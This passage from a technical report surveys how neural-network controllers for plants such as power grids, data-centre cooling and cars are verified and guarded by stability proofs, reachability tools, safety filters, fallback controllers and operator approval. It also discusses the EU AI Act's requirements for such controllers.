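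The scalar plant has no finite gain on its own, because its deviations grow. Suppose that a conventional controller with k = 0.6 stabilises it and a neural network adds a correction n(x):

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + n(x(t))

Without the network, a constant push of 1 would move the plant to 2, and no other input has a proportionally larger effect. The plant's gain is therefore 2, and any network with a gain below 0.5 leaves the loop stable. This limit is stricter than necessary because it does not account for the direction of the correction. With n(x) = −1.4x, each step multiplies the deviation by −0.9, so the loop is stable even though the network's gain is almost three times the limit.

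H-infinity control goes further and designs the controller for the worst disturbance. It chooses the controller K that solves

minimise over K, maximise over w: ‖z‖ / ‖w‖

Here w is the disturbance, and z is the quantity the engineer wants to keep small, such as the voltage deviation. If w is the sensor error and z is the deviation, the ratio for the scalar plant equals the worst case calculated earlier, 1.2 for k = 0.6.

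By the small-gain theorem, a loop with a worst-case ratio of 1.2 stays stable if the sensor error is less than 1/1.2, or about 0.83, times the deviation, which matches the limit found earlier. A smaller ratio therefore also allows larger model errors. But standard H-infinity methods assume a linear plant model and produce a linear controller, so they can't certify an already trained neural network.

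### Limiting a network's sensitivity

Applying the small-gain condition to a neural network requires an upper bound on the network's gain. The usual choice is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. If the network outputs zero when the plant is on target, its gain can't exceed this constant.

A simple way to estimate a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply together the largest magnification in each layer. If three layers can magnify changes by factors of 2, 2 and 1, the constant is at most 4. To bring that bound below 0.5 for the scalar plant, the engineer could halve the weights in every layer, which gives 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and then shrink them slightly more. Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*, rescale the weights in a similar way during training whenever the estimate exceeds the certified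 limit.

The estimate is often too high because the changes that one layer magnifies most may not be the ones the next layer magnifies most. Rescaling can then make the controller weaker than it needs to be.

Jin and Lavaei's main method is less restrictive. It sets separate lower and upper limits on how strongly each command may respond to each measurement, and an optimisation program checks whether the loop is stable for every policy within those limits. On the scalar plant, the correction's slope could be anywhere between −1.5 and 0.5, which includes the −1.4 that the small-gain condition excluded. The guarantee also holds while the policy is still learning, provided the policy stays within the limits. But the linear part of the plant must be stable without the learned controller.

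### A quantity that must fall

A Lyapunov function V resembles the energy of a pendulum slowing down through friction. It is zero when the plant is on target and positive everywhere else, and it must fall at every step:

V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) < 0

For the scalar plant with k = 0.6 and a perfect sensor, V = x² is a Lyapunov function because each step reduces it to a quarter of its previous value. The proof holds for any number of steps, so they don't need to be simulated.

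Such a proof may hold only in part of the state space. If the actuator can move the scalar plant by at most 1 unit per step, x² falls only when the deviation is between −10 and 10. A designer who tested only deviations up to 5 would see x² fall every time and might wrongly conclude that it always does. A learned Lyapunov function therefore needs a verifier that covers every state in the claimed region.

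In *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include the Lyapunov condition in training. Their controller makes wind turbines on a small grid release some of their rotational energy when the grid's frequency drops. An optimisation program first calculates good responses to many sudden changes in demand, and a neural network learns to imitate these responses. The plant model tracks a diesel generator's speed, mechanical power and valve position, and the turbine's rotor speed. The Lyapunov function V is a weighted sum of the squares and products of these quantities, and training adjusts its weights and the network's together.

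The network's nonlinear units make the condition hard to check directly. One common type, tanh, gives an output between 0 and 1 times its input. Kamal and colleagues replace each unit with such a range, which leaves a matrix inequality to satisfy. If the condition holds for everything in the range, it also holds for the actual network, though some stable controllers will fail the test.

The paper proves that its linear model returns to its target after a disturbance has ended. The proof doesn't limit how far the frequency falls first, which is what operators worry about when a generator trips. To assess that drop, the paper relies on simulations of a 33-node grid with more detailed equations. In tests with several turbines, it describes the frequency as staying close to its safety limits, which is weaker than a guarantee of staying inside them.

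Another approach gives the network a structure that keeps the loop stable whatever weights it learns. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (2020) warns that a controller can behave reasonably in training and still destabilise the grid in testing, even with a high penalty on frequency deviations. It derives a suitable structure from the grid's equations and Lyapunov theory. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) uses a monotonic network, whose output moves in only one direction as its input rises.

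Researchers don't always have a formula for V, the Lyapunov function. Cui and Zhang (2021) had none for grids whose lines lose energy, so in *Lyapunov-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Power System Transient Stability* they trained a second neural network to serve as V. They then penalised control actions that violated the Lyapunov conditions. The resulting controller was stable in their case study, but the penalty discourages violations without ruling them out.

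Checking a learned function also gets harder as the grid grows. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) rigorously verifies its learned energy function on small systems but only tests it on medium-sized ones. It argues that success on enough systems of both sizes makes a rigorous guarantee for the medium-sized ones "almost assured". That expectation may be reasonable, but the guarantee remains unproven.

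### Following every possible state

Reachability analysis, which doesn't need a Lyapunov function, starts with a set of possible states and calculates a set that is certain to contain every state the plant could be in one step later. It repeats this for a fixed number of steps. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for that period.

The calculated sets are usually larger than the true ones, and the excess can grow quickly. A network with two ReLUs can represent the controller with k = 0.6 exactly:

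u = −0.6 × max(0, x) + 0.6 × max(0, −x)

If x starts anywhere between −1 and 1, each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, so the command u is between −0.6 and 0.6. The plant adds 1.1x, which is between −1.1 and 1.1. Adding the two ranges gives a next deviation between −1.7 and 1.7. Repeating the calculation from this wider range gives the range after the second step.

| Step | True range of x | Calculated range |
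|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1.7 to 1.7 |
| 2 | −0.25 to 0.25 | −2.89 to 2.89 |

After two steps, the calculated range is almost 12 times too wide, and it is growing even though the true range is shrinking. The calculation treats the ranges of x and u as independent, so it allows x = 1 together with u = 0.6, although this controller never pushes in the same direction as the deviation. It therefore ignores the feedback that makes the loop stable.

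One remedy is to split the starting range into smaller pieces. For x between 0.9 and 1, the command is between −0.6 and −0.54, so the next deviation is between 0.39 and 0.56. The true range is 0.45 to 0.5, so the excess is now small. But covering the range from −1 to 1 takes 20 pieces of this width. With six uncertain quantities instead of one, it would take 20⁶, or 64 million.

Better tools track how the command depends on the state. If a tool shows that the command is always within 0.05 of −0.6x, the next deviation is 0.5x plus or minus 0.05. The calculated limit then shrinks with the true range, from 1 to 0.55 to 0.325. CROWN-Reach, for example, bounds the network's output with linear functions and combines them with polynomial approximations of the plant's motion.

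### The size of the problems solved

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, compares such tools on control loops that contain neural networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on 12 benchmark problems. The networks have at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. None of the problems involves a power grid, a traffic network or a chemical plant. The table shows how long three of the tools took to complete a proof.

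| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its distance when the car ahead slows | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Drone reaches and holds a height | 33 s | 3,466 s | No proof |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | 412 s | 135 s | No proof |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, trained on sets of states | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | No proof | No result listed | No proof |

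The choice of tool mattered a lot for the drone. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting states into 1,024 pieces and took about 100 times as long as CORA. JuliaReach could prove the result only for starting positions and speeds within a hundredth of the required range.

In the docking problem, simulated runs looked stable, but the set that CORA calculated grew too large to be useful. Sasaki and colleagues mainly blame the nonlinear safety limit, in which the permitted speed depends on the distance. They also suspect that frequent control steps make the analysis more conservative. Most of the tools failed on the problem of balancing a pole on a cart, where the controller issues a new command every 0.02 seconds. CORA succeeded only when the starting set was shrunk to 40 per cent of its width in each dimension.

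Training can make a controller easier to verify. The fourth row's controller learned from whole sets of states at a time, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than it verified the ordinary controller for the same task. Training with disturbances may therefore be worthwhile even when it does little to improve test results.

The tools can also prove that a controller fails. VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, uses nine small networks to choose an instruction for the pilot every second, such as "do not descend". In the benchmark, an aircraft descends from about 130 feet above another and must stay more than 100 feet above or below it for ten seconds. The pilot can follow each instruction with one of several accelerations.

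CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that an aircraft descending at 19.5 feet per second stays clear of the other aircraft even if the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the two closest. At 22.5 feet per second, it stayed clear only if the pilot always picked the middle acceleration, and at 25.5 or more, the two aircraft came too close in both cases. CORA found each violation in less than a tenth of a second. The proofs assume that the pilot always follows one of these two rules, but the full problem allows any sequence of permitted accelerations.

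The set of solved problems was almost the same as in 2025. Sasaki and colleagues note that tools that analyse a network in isolation can handle larger networks. A closed-loop tool has to repeat that analysis at every control step and carry forward the excess from all earlier steps.

In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) analysed neural networks that estimate the cheapest way to run a grid with up to 793 buses. The largest network had three hidden layers of 250 neurons each. The researchers calculated an upper bound on how far its answers could violate the grid's operating limits when each load is between 60 and 100 per cent of its nominal value. They also trained some networks to reduce such bounds.

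For the 793-bus grid, this training cut the upper limit on voltage violations from 53 to 0.35 times the nominal voltage. Giraud and colleagues call the constraints verified, meaning that each violation has an upper limit, though violations could still occur. They acknowledge that a voltage error of 0.35 would be far too large for a real grid.

The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. In 5,000 test cases, the worst voltage violation was 0.01 with ordinary training and 0.05 with the new training. The figure of 53 is therefore probably so high more because the network is hard to analyse than because it is dangerous. The true worst case for each network is between its test result and its upper limit.

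These limits also apply to one answer at a time. Giraud and colleagues leave for future work the constraints that link successive steps, such as how fast a generator can change its output. Their analysis handles much larger grids than Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis's, but it doesn't yet cover a closed loop.

### Adding a perception model

A camera image contains far more values than any ARCH-COMP controller takes as input, and nobody has an equation for how fog changes the image. Researchers therefore try to prove a simpler property of the perception model and pair the model with a controller that can tolerate the errors that property allows.

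*Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* does this for a car that judges road friction from images. It calls certificates for predictions alone "inherently limited", partly because many wrong predictions do no harm. A car that mistakes rain for snow drives more slowly than necessary, but one that mistakes snow for sunshine may skid. The method therefore defines a set of safe answers for each label and certifies only that the prediction stays in this set.

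To get the certificate, it adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes the most common label. An attack can't push the answer out of the safe set if its total size is below

(v/2) × (Φ⁻¹(Pₐ) − Φ⁻¹(P_b))

Here v is the standard deviation of the noise, Pₐ is the share of copies that get the most common label, and P_b is the share that get the most common unsafe label. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With v = 0.5, Pₐ = 90 per cent and P_b = 10 per cent, the limit is about 0.64.

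The label gives a range for the tyres' grip in corners, and an adaptive steering controller chooses a speed and settings that keep the car stable across the whole range. A second version predicts the grip as a number with a certified range. Its guarantee holds for attacks of any chosen size, because allowing for larger attacks widens the range and makes the car slow down or stop. Both versions assume that the range contains the true grip, and the second also needs a known limit on the model's ordinary error.

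In tests with images from a driving simulator, attacks raised the measure of instability from 0 to 200. The label-based version reduced it to 6.4 at the best noise setting. The second version reduced it to 0 on the simulator images and on two sets of real road images, with almost no loss of speed.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use perception contracts, which start from what the controller can tolerate. A contract M(x) lists the outputs that a perception model may give when the true state is x. It has to meet two conditions within an invariant set R:

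- Conformance: in every weather condition covered, the model's actual output is in M(x).
- Correctness: for every output in M(x), the controller's command keeps the next state in R.

For the scalar plant with k = 0.6, let R be the deviations from −1 to 1. A contract that allows any reading within 0.83 of the true deviation is correct, because 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.83 is just below 1. The perception model can therefore be very inaccurate without endangering the plant, so nobody has to prove that it is accurate.

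In use, a car knows only the output and not the true state, so Miao and colleagues reverse the contract. Given an output, a second neural network estimates the set of true states that could have produced it, and the controller acts as if the riskiest of them were real. They prove that the car stays in R under three assumptions:

- The controller would keep the car in R if perception were perfect.
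- The estimated set always contains the true state.
- A command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in every less risky one.

The third assumption is reasonable for braking, because a car that brakes early enough for a near obstacle will also stop for a distant one. It is more doubtful for steering. If the riskiest possible position is at the left edge of the lane, the controller steers right, which is wrong if the car is actually right of centre.

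Miao and colleagues tested lane keeping and distance keeping in 54 simulated scenarios that combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only nine, all in clear weather, were safe with the learned perception models. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and increased the average journey time by only 2.8 per cent.

The 12 remaining failures happened because the estimated set didn't contain the true state. In separate test data, it contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. If misses were independent, the chance of having none in 100 readings would be about one in 10,000. Many misses are clearly harmless, because the correction worked in 33 scenarios, but the theorem doesn't cover a run that includes a miss.

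### The proof covers a model

The main objection to these methods is that they prove properties of equations, and the real plant may behave differently. In one ARCH-COMP problem, a small change in the equations changed the result. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that a neural network moves a pendulum into a required range in time, assuming that it issues a new command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, can only model a controller that acts continuously, and it found that the same network fails under that assumption.

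The software can also differ from the model. Bulusu lists mismatches between formal models and the code inside devices as one of the main gaps in research on physical systems. For example, rounding errors can build up when a computer runs a controller designed for continuous time.

One answer is to prove the property for a range of plants. With k = 0.6 and a sensor error of up to 0.1, the scalar plant's state stays between −1 and 1 even if it would grow by 54 per cent a step without control, rather than 10 per cent. However, larger uncertainties produce larger sets, and reachability tools already have difficulty with small ones.

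The small-gain theorem can sometimes cover behavior the model leaves out, such as the bending of the flexible beam, which a wider range of parameters can't. An engineer can treat the difference between the beam and the model as an unknown component, measure its gain at different vibration frequencies, and check that the loop tolerates any component with up to that gain. The result still depends on those measurements, but it doesn't require an exact equation for the vibrations.

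A proof also requires stating its assumptions, which makes failures easier to explain. Miao and colleagues could trace all 12 of their failures to one assumption, whereas a failed road test might have left several possible causes. Some assumptions are also easy to check during operation. For example, a controller's computer can measure whether each command was ready on time, even though it can't tell whether every equation in the proof is right.

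## Runtime limits, fallback controllers and operator approval

One simple runtime monitor is a computer that checks whether each of a learned controller's commands is ready on time. Engineers can also limit the commands, add a filter that replaces unsafe ones, keep a simpler controller in reserve, install protective devices, and require a person to approve each action. If these safeguards always worked, it might not matter whether the learned controller was robust.

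### Limiting each command

The simplest layer caps the size of a command and how fast it can change. Fixed caps don't need a sensor or a model of the plant, so false readings can't affect them. But they allow or block a command regardless of whether it is dangerous in the plant's present state.

A cap on how fast the command can change can itself prevent a plant from settling. If the command to the scalar plant with k = 0.6 can change by at most 0.1 per step, the plant still settles from a deviation of 1. From a deviation of 3, the correction builds up too slowly and then can't reverse in time, so the plant swings to about −4.2 and then to about 14. Without the cap, it would settle from either starting point.

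A safety filter instead works out at every step which commands are acceptable. A common design uses a control barrier function, h(x), which is zero or positive while the plant is within its limits and negative outside them. The filter accepts a command only if

h(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − η) × h(x(t)), with η between 0 and 1

Each step can therefore use up at most a fraction η of the remaining margin, and h never becomes negative. If the network's command fails the test, the filter substitutes the closest command that passes.

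Suppose the scalar plant must stay below x = 1, so that h = 1 − x, and let η = 0.5. At x = 0.8 the condition is

1 − (1.1 × 0.8 + u) ≥ 0.5 × 0.2, so u ≤ 0.02

If the network proposes 0.3, the filter sends 0.02 and the plant moves to 0.9. The original command would have taken it to 1.18.

The filter needs an accurate plant model because it predicts the next state. If the uncontrolled plant grew by 30 per cent a step instead of the modelled 10, the approved command of 0.02 would take it to 1.06. The actuator also has to be strong enough. The weak actuator from the earlier example, limited to 1 unit per step, can't bring the plant back from beyond x = 10, so with a safety limit of 12 the filter could have no acceptable command left. A function h therefore qualifies as a control barrier function only if every state within the limits has at least one available command that meets the condition.

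### A controller in reserve

In the Simplex arrangement, the learned controller runs the plant until a monitor finds that the plant is close to a state from which a simpler, trusted controller couldn't recover it. The trusted controller then takes over. Engineers have to verify only the monitor, the trusted controller and the switch between them, not the neural network.

The monitor must act well before the point of no return, because one last bad command could push the plant outwards at full force. With the weak actuator, such a command takes the scalar plant from x to 1.1x + 1. This stays below 10 only if x is below about 8.18, so the monitor might hand over at 8.1. If it waited until 9, a single bad command could take the plant to 10.9, which is beyond recovery.

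Recovery can also be slow. If the bad command takes x from 8.1 to 9.91, the trusted controller must push at full force for 48 steps before easing off. The monitor shouldn't return control to the network as soon as x falls below 8.1, because a faulty network could then keep the plant near the edge indefinitely.

Protection devices operate independently of both controllers. A protective relay measures the current in a power line and opens a breaker if the current is too high for too long. An interlock blocks a forbidden combination, such as opening a fuel valve while the ventilation fan is off. These devices work best with their own sensors and wiring, because a fault in the controller's sensors or wiring then doesn't affect them.

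Protective devices such as relays mainly protect equipment and people, and may do so by stopping the service. On a grid, relays limit the damage to each line by disconnecting it, but they don't limit the harm to people who need electricity, because a series of correct disconnections can still end in a blackout.

### Cooling systems with layers of limits

Cooling has the most detailed public accounts of learned control on real equipment. In 2016, Google and DeepMind introduced a system that recommended data-centre cooling settings for staff to apply by hand. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, explain that the operators learned useful practices from the recommendations but found that applying them took too much effort. Google therefore let the system control the cooling directly in several data centres.

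Every five minutes, neural networks in Google's system predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system discards low-confidence actions and checks the rest against limits set by the operators. The local control system then checks the chosen action against its own limits. Operators can return to the conventional rules at any time. Google also restricted the system to a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety.

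Google reported that the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12 to about 30 per cent over nine months. It measured this against a historical baseline, so other changes may have contributed. Gasparik and colleagues don't report how often the limits or the operators overrode the system.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count the Google system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may have been predictive control. But *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), by a team from DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane, describes its own core algorithm as similar to the Google system's. Either way, a neural network's predictions help decide what the equipment does.

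Luo and colleagues report in much more detail how the layers performed. Their learned controller ran the chillers, pumps and cooling towers at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes it could choose 12 settings, mostly set-points for conventional controllers. In each three-month trial, it ran on alternate days with Trane's conventional controller. The learned controller used 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other.

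It had to obey 59 limits on its actions at all times. Another 24 limits applied to what the sensors would read later, such as water temperatures. To enforce these, the controller kept an action only if

predicted reading + α × disagreement between the networks ≤ limit

The disagreement is the standard deviation of predictions from several neural networks, and α sets how cautious the filter is. For a lower limit, the signs reverse. The filter can't guarantee that the limits are met if the predictions are wrong, but it met them about as often as the conventional controller did.

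The filter depended on the same neural networks it was meant to restrain. The conventional controller had kept many settings the same throughout the historical data, so early networks learned to predict well without using the proposed action. A filter relying on one of these networks could give the same result for every action. Luo and colleagues found the problem, which ordinary prediction error hadn't revealed, by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected.

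The limits were also hard to specify. Some combinations of limits left the controller with no permitted action. The conventional controller also sometimes took actions that the learned one wasn't allowed to take. The team relaxed those limits after discussing them with Trane. Facility managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but had never needed to list every rule in advance.

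Sensors drifted, stuck at one value or gave physically impossible readings. Automatic checks caught many of these faults, and the system filled short gaps with recent measurements. Staff found other faults only by watching the controller closely or after it had lost control of the plant.

These layers had an advantage over a mathematical proof about the network because the team retrained the networks every day. A proof about Monday's version wouldn't have covered Tuesday's, while the 59 action limits applied to both.

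*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a learned controller on the air-cooling units of a large working data centre. Over 2,000 hours of experiments, the controller saved 14 to 21 per cent of the cooling system's energy without breaking a safety or operating limit. This is a good result, but a test of this length could easily miss rare faults. A fault that caused a violation every two months on average would have about a one in four chance of not appearing in 2,000 hours.

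Enforcing limits on a controller's actions can work better than penalizing violations during training. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a controller learned by imitation and a separate step then corrected its actions. This controller had far fewer temperature violations than controllers that learned from penalties in the reward. The training methods also differed, so the correction step may not explain the whole difference.

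*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) reviews deep reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres and reports that deployment is still at an early stage. Meta trained its airflow controller in a simulator because learning on live equipment could have caused overheating, according to its paper *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024).

*LC-Opt* (2025) proposes a "shadow mode" before a controller takes over. The controller receives live readings and calculates commands while the existing system keeps running the plant, and staff compare the two systems' commands. This is a safe way to find bad sensor data or absurd commands. Shadow mode can't show whether the new controller's errors would build up, because the controller's commands never affect its next readings.

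### A distillation column and a hundred cars

In early 2022, reinforcement-learning software from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, also directly controlled part of a distillation column for 35 days at a chemical plant now owned by ENEOS Materials. Operators had previously adjusted the valves there by hand because conventional automatic control didn't work well enough.

ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after about a year of use. The two companies reported that it had kept the process stable through seasonal changes in temperature and used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. This comparison comes from the vendor and its customer, and it does not show how the controller performs against other automatic controllers. The year of operation is useful evidence that the controller is robust to ordinary disturbances, but not that it is robust to false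 readings.

Reinforcement learning can also adjust an operating recipe instead of commanding valves directly. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) tests this on a simulated polymer reactor, where the recipe consists of simple instructions such as holding a value or raising it steadily until some condition is met. The paper notes that people still typically run or supervise chemical processes. An operator can read the recipe before using it, which would be impossible with thousands of separate valve commands.

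The CIRCLES research consortium tested a similar division of labour in November 2022. Over several days, it put about 100 cars into morning traffic on a motorway near Nashville to smooth out stop-and-go waves. The learned policy chose a target speed and following gap for the car's own cruise control, and a driver could always brake. The researchers estimated energy savings of 15 to 20 per cent in traffic around the controlled cars. That estimate relies on roadside video, so it is less certain than a direct fuel measurement. The test shows little about how the learned policy would perform without its safeguards, because the cruise control and the driver were always there.

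### Advice in a grid control room

GridOptions, the advice tool at the Dutch grid operator TenneT, gives operators more time to decide. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a first version covering nine substations on part of the 110-kilovolt grid. Each evening, the tool gives operators several switching plans for the next day and shows how heavily each would load the lines. The operator chooses one plan or none. Relatively simple plans often reduced the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent.

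GridOptions has no trained policy. It calculates the flows for many possible layouts, discards those that overload lines, and searches for good sequences of the remaining layouts. It therefore provides evidence about operators using computer-generated advice, but not about the robustness of a neural network.

Viebahn and colleagues found that new plans every day could overload operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar plan before they can use it. The first deployment therefore uses a fixed shortlist, which the team reviews with operators about once a month. The shortlist makes careful approval more realistic, but it leaves out plans that might suit a particular day better.

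The faster of two standard flow calculations used to check plans ignores voltage. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* that a plan which passes this check may still have problems with voltage, stability or protective devices. GridOptions runs a fuller calculation on its selected plans, but this doesn't cover stability either. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, reports that the fuller calculations in existing switching tools are too slow for use within the day.

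Groeneveld and colleagues also compared an exact search with a heuristic one on a badly congested day. The exact search found plans that removed the overloads with little switching, and the heuristic missed them. Operators can reject a bad plan, but their approval can't correct this kind of error because they only see the plans that the search proposes.

TenneT's operators have final authority over switching, and the GridOptions tool takes no action itself. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, several of whom work for grid operators, write that the tool still needs measures of its uncertainty and robustness. They want evidence that it is reliable before it gets more authority.

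### How operators respond to advice

Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, observed eight TenneT operators over two half-shifts. The operators routinely compared several systems before acting, partly because they are responsible for the decision. In one incident, the load on a network branch rose to 110 per cent although the forecast showed no congestion. The operator noticed the mismatch and prepared a backup plan. When the load reached 120 per cent, the operator simulated two ways of rerouting the power and rejected both as inadequate.

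This is encouraging because the operator didn't simply trust the forecast. But Koster also found that checking took time and effort, and that under pressure operators sometimes watched only the display of line loads. They would have had little time to question a recommendation just when a mistake mattered most. Koster studied only eight people in one control room and didn't give them deliberately wrong recommendations, so the study can't establish how often operators catch bad advice.

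Experiments in other settings are less reassuring. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) summarises work by Skitka and colleagues in which people using very reliable but imperfect automated aids did worse than people with no aid. Those with aids missed 55 per cent of the events that the automation failed to report, and followed its incorrect advice almost every time. Grid operators have more training and better ways to check advice, so the same rates may not apply to them.

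Explanations may help less than one would hope. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. The explanations didn't improve accuracy over showing only the AI's answer and its confidence. Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect the choice of plans in GridOptions to reduce both excessive trust and excessive distrust, but they don't report testing this.

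Operators' reliance may also grow over the years. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) warn that persuasive recommendations could cause staff to lose their expertise, which could be catastrophic when the system fails. They recommend regular training and manual problem-solving. Their warning is based on experience with other automation, not on measurements from a control room.

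The number of decisions limits human approval as well. A controller that acts every five minutes would ask for 288 approvals a day, and Google's operators had already found it too laborious to carry out such advice by hand. A person can approve a daily switching plan or a new operating range. For faster decisions, people can realistically supervise the controller and step in, but they can't examine every command. (The law may require some form of human oversight even then.)

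### Can the layers replace a robust model?

The best argument for relying on the layers is that they can restrict any network, even one an attacker has corrupted. If commands between −0.1 and 0.1 are harmless in every state, the network can't cause harm through a working limiter with that range. A correct Simplex monitor can likewise tolerate any command from the network. A short rule or a simple controller is usually easier to check than millions of learned numbers.

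That argument assumes that the layers have accurate information about the plant's state. Suppose the scalar plant is at 0.8 but its sensor reads 0.3. The safety filter calculates that any command up to 0.32 is acceptable, so it passes the network's command of 0.3. The plant moves to 1.18 and exceeds its limit, although the filter has worked as designed. An engineer can add a margin for small sensor errors, but a margin large enough for any possible false reading would leave almost no useful commands.

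Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran while replaying recordings of normal readings to the systems that monitored them. The controller involved no machine learning, but a safety filter or an operator overseeing a machine-learning controller would also have little reason to intervene if they received such recordings. Bulusu notes more generally that replayed messages can look like legitimate sensor updates, and that software checks on a controller don't stop someone from deceiving its sensors physically.

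False readings affect some layers much more than others:

| Layer | What false readings can do | What else can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed command limits | Nothing | A permitted command that is harmful in the present state |
| Barrier-function filter | Make a harmful command look acceptable | A wrong plant model or a weak actuator |
| Simplex monitor | Delay the handover, or mislead the trusted controller | A handover point too close to the edge |
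| Relay or interlock with its own sensor | Nothing, unless they come from that sensor | Wrong settings, or harm caused by the shutdown itself |
| Operator | Make the displays look normal | Too little time, or too much trust in the advice |

Safety layers that use the same sensors may all fail together if a reading is false, so an independent measurement adds more protection than another such layer. The engineer-designed wind-farm controller, for example, stayed safe in the worst case because it had a trusted wind-direction measurement.

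A filter can have correct readings and still enforce limits that are wrong for the situation. Grid operators normally want the network to survive the loss of any one component. Koster reports that they sometimes allow loads of 100 to 120 per cent of the level that this rule permits, taking account of how well particular cables cool. In an emergency, they may give up the spare capacity in one area to relieve an overload. A filter that always enforced the normal rule would block both actions, and one with looser limits would permit them even when they weren't justified. Authorised people therefore need a way to change the filter's limits, and that mechanism also has to be protected from mistakes and attackers.

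Frequent intervention can disturb the control loop, as the cap on the rate of change did. It can also corrupt later training. In Luo and colleagues' trials, the building's own control system could alter an action before passing it to the equipment. If a controller in such a system learns from the commands it proposed instead of those the equipment received, it will learn the wrong effects. Engineers therefore have to test the network and its protective layers together, and record every intervention.

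If a network is fragile, frequent interventions also reduce the benefits that justified using it. If a learned controller saves 13 per cent of a plant's energy but a monitor hands control to the conventional system half the time, the saving drops to about 6.5 per cent, assuming the handovers are spread evenly. A car that brakes for every doubtful reading may avoid hitting anything ahead but still be useless or get hit from behind. Runtime limits, fallback controllers and operator approval can make a network's mistakes less dangerous, but the network has to be robust enough that these safeguards seldom have to intervene.

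## What laws and technical standards require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require the makers of some learned controllers to show that those controllers are robust. This duty was due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies would have used to comply were late. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, therefore set two later dates. Systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III) must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in products that other EU laws already regulate (Annex I) must do so from 2 August 2028.

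A controller already on the market by then is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, so a manufacturer that has sold one can keep selling identical ones. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. It isn't clear whether retraining counts as a design change, which matters for controllers like the one Luo and colleagues retrained every day.

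### Which controllers the AI Act covers

Annex III includes AI used as a "safety component" in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the amended definition, a safety component is one that is meant to reduce risks to people or property, or that would endanger them if it failed. AI used only for purposes such as optimising performance doesn't count unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

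A learned voltage controller is hard to classify under the amended definition. It cuts power losses, which is optimisation, but a bad command from it can push household voltage above the limit. The definition seems to include the controller if that over-voltage would be dangerous.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published seven weeks before the amendment was adopted, take the opposite position. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, they cover only systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, not those that merely optimise. The organisation using the system must also be an officially designated "critical entity" for the system to count as high-risk. The same voltage controller could therefore be high-risk at one electricity distributor and not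 at another.

Among the examples in the European Commission's draft, a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, while one that only analyses traffic flow is not. The systems in the electricity examples mostly forecast, detect problems or advise, and none of them switches lines or sets voltages. One predicts imbalances on the grid. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability, but doesn't classify the system as high-risk because the link to harm is indirect.

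The Commission's reasons for these examples aren't always consistent. It classes a system that spots heavy loads on weak bridges as high-risk, even though it notes that people could manage the bridge without it. Yet one of its reasons for excluding the traffic-analysis system from that category is that traffic could run without it.

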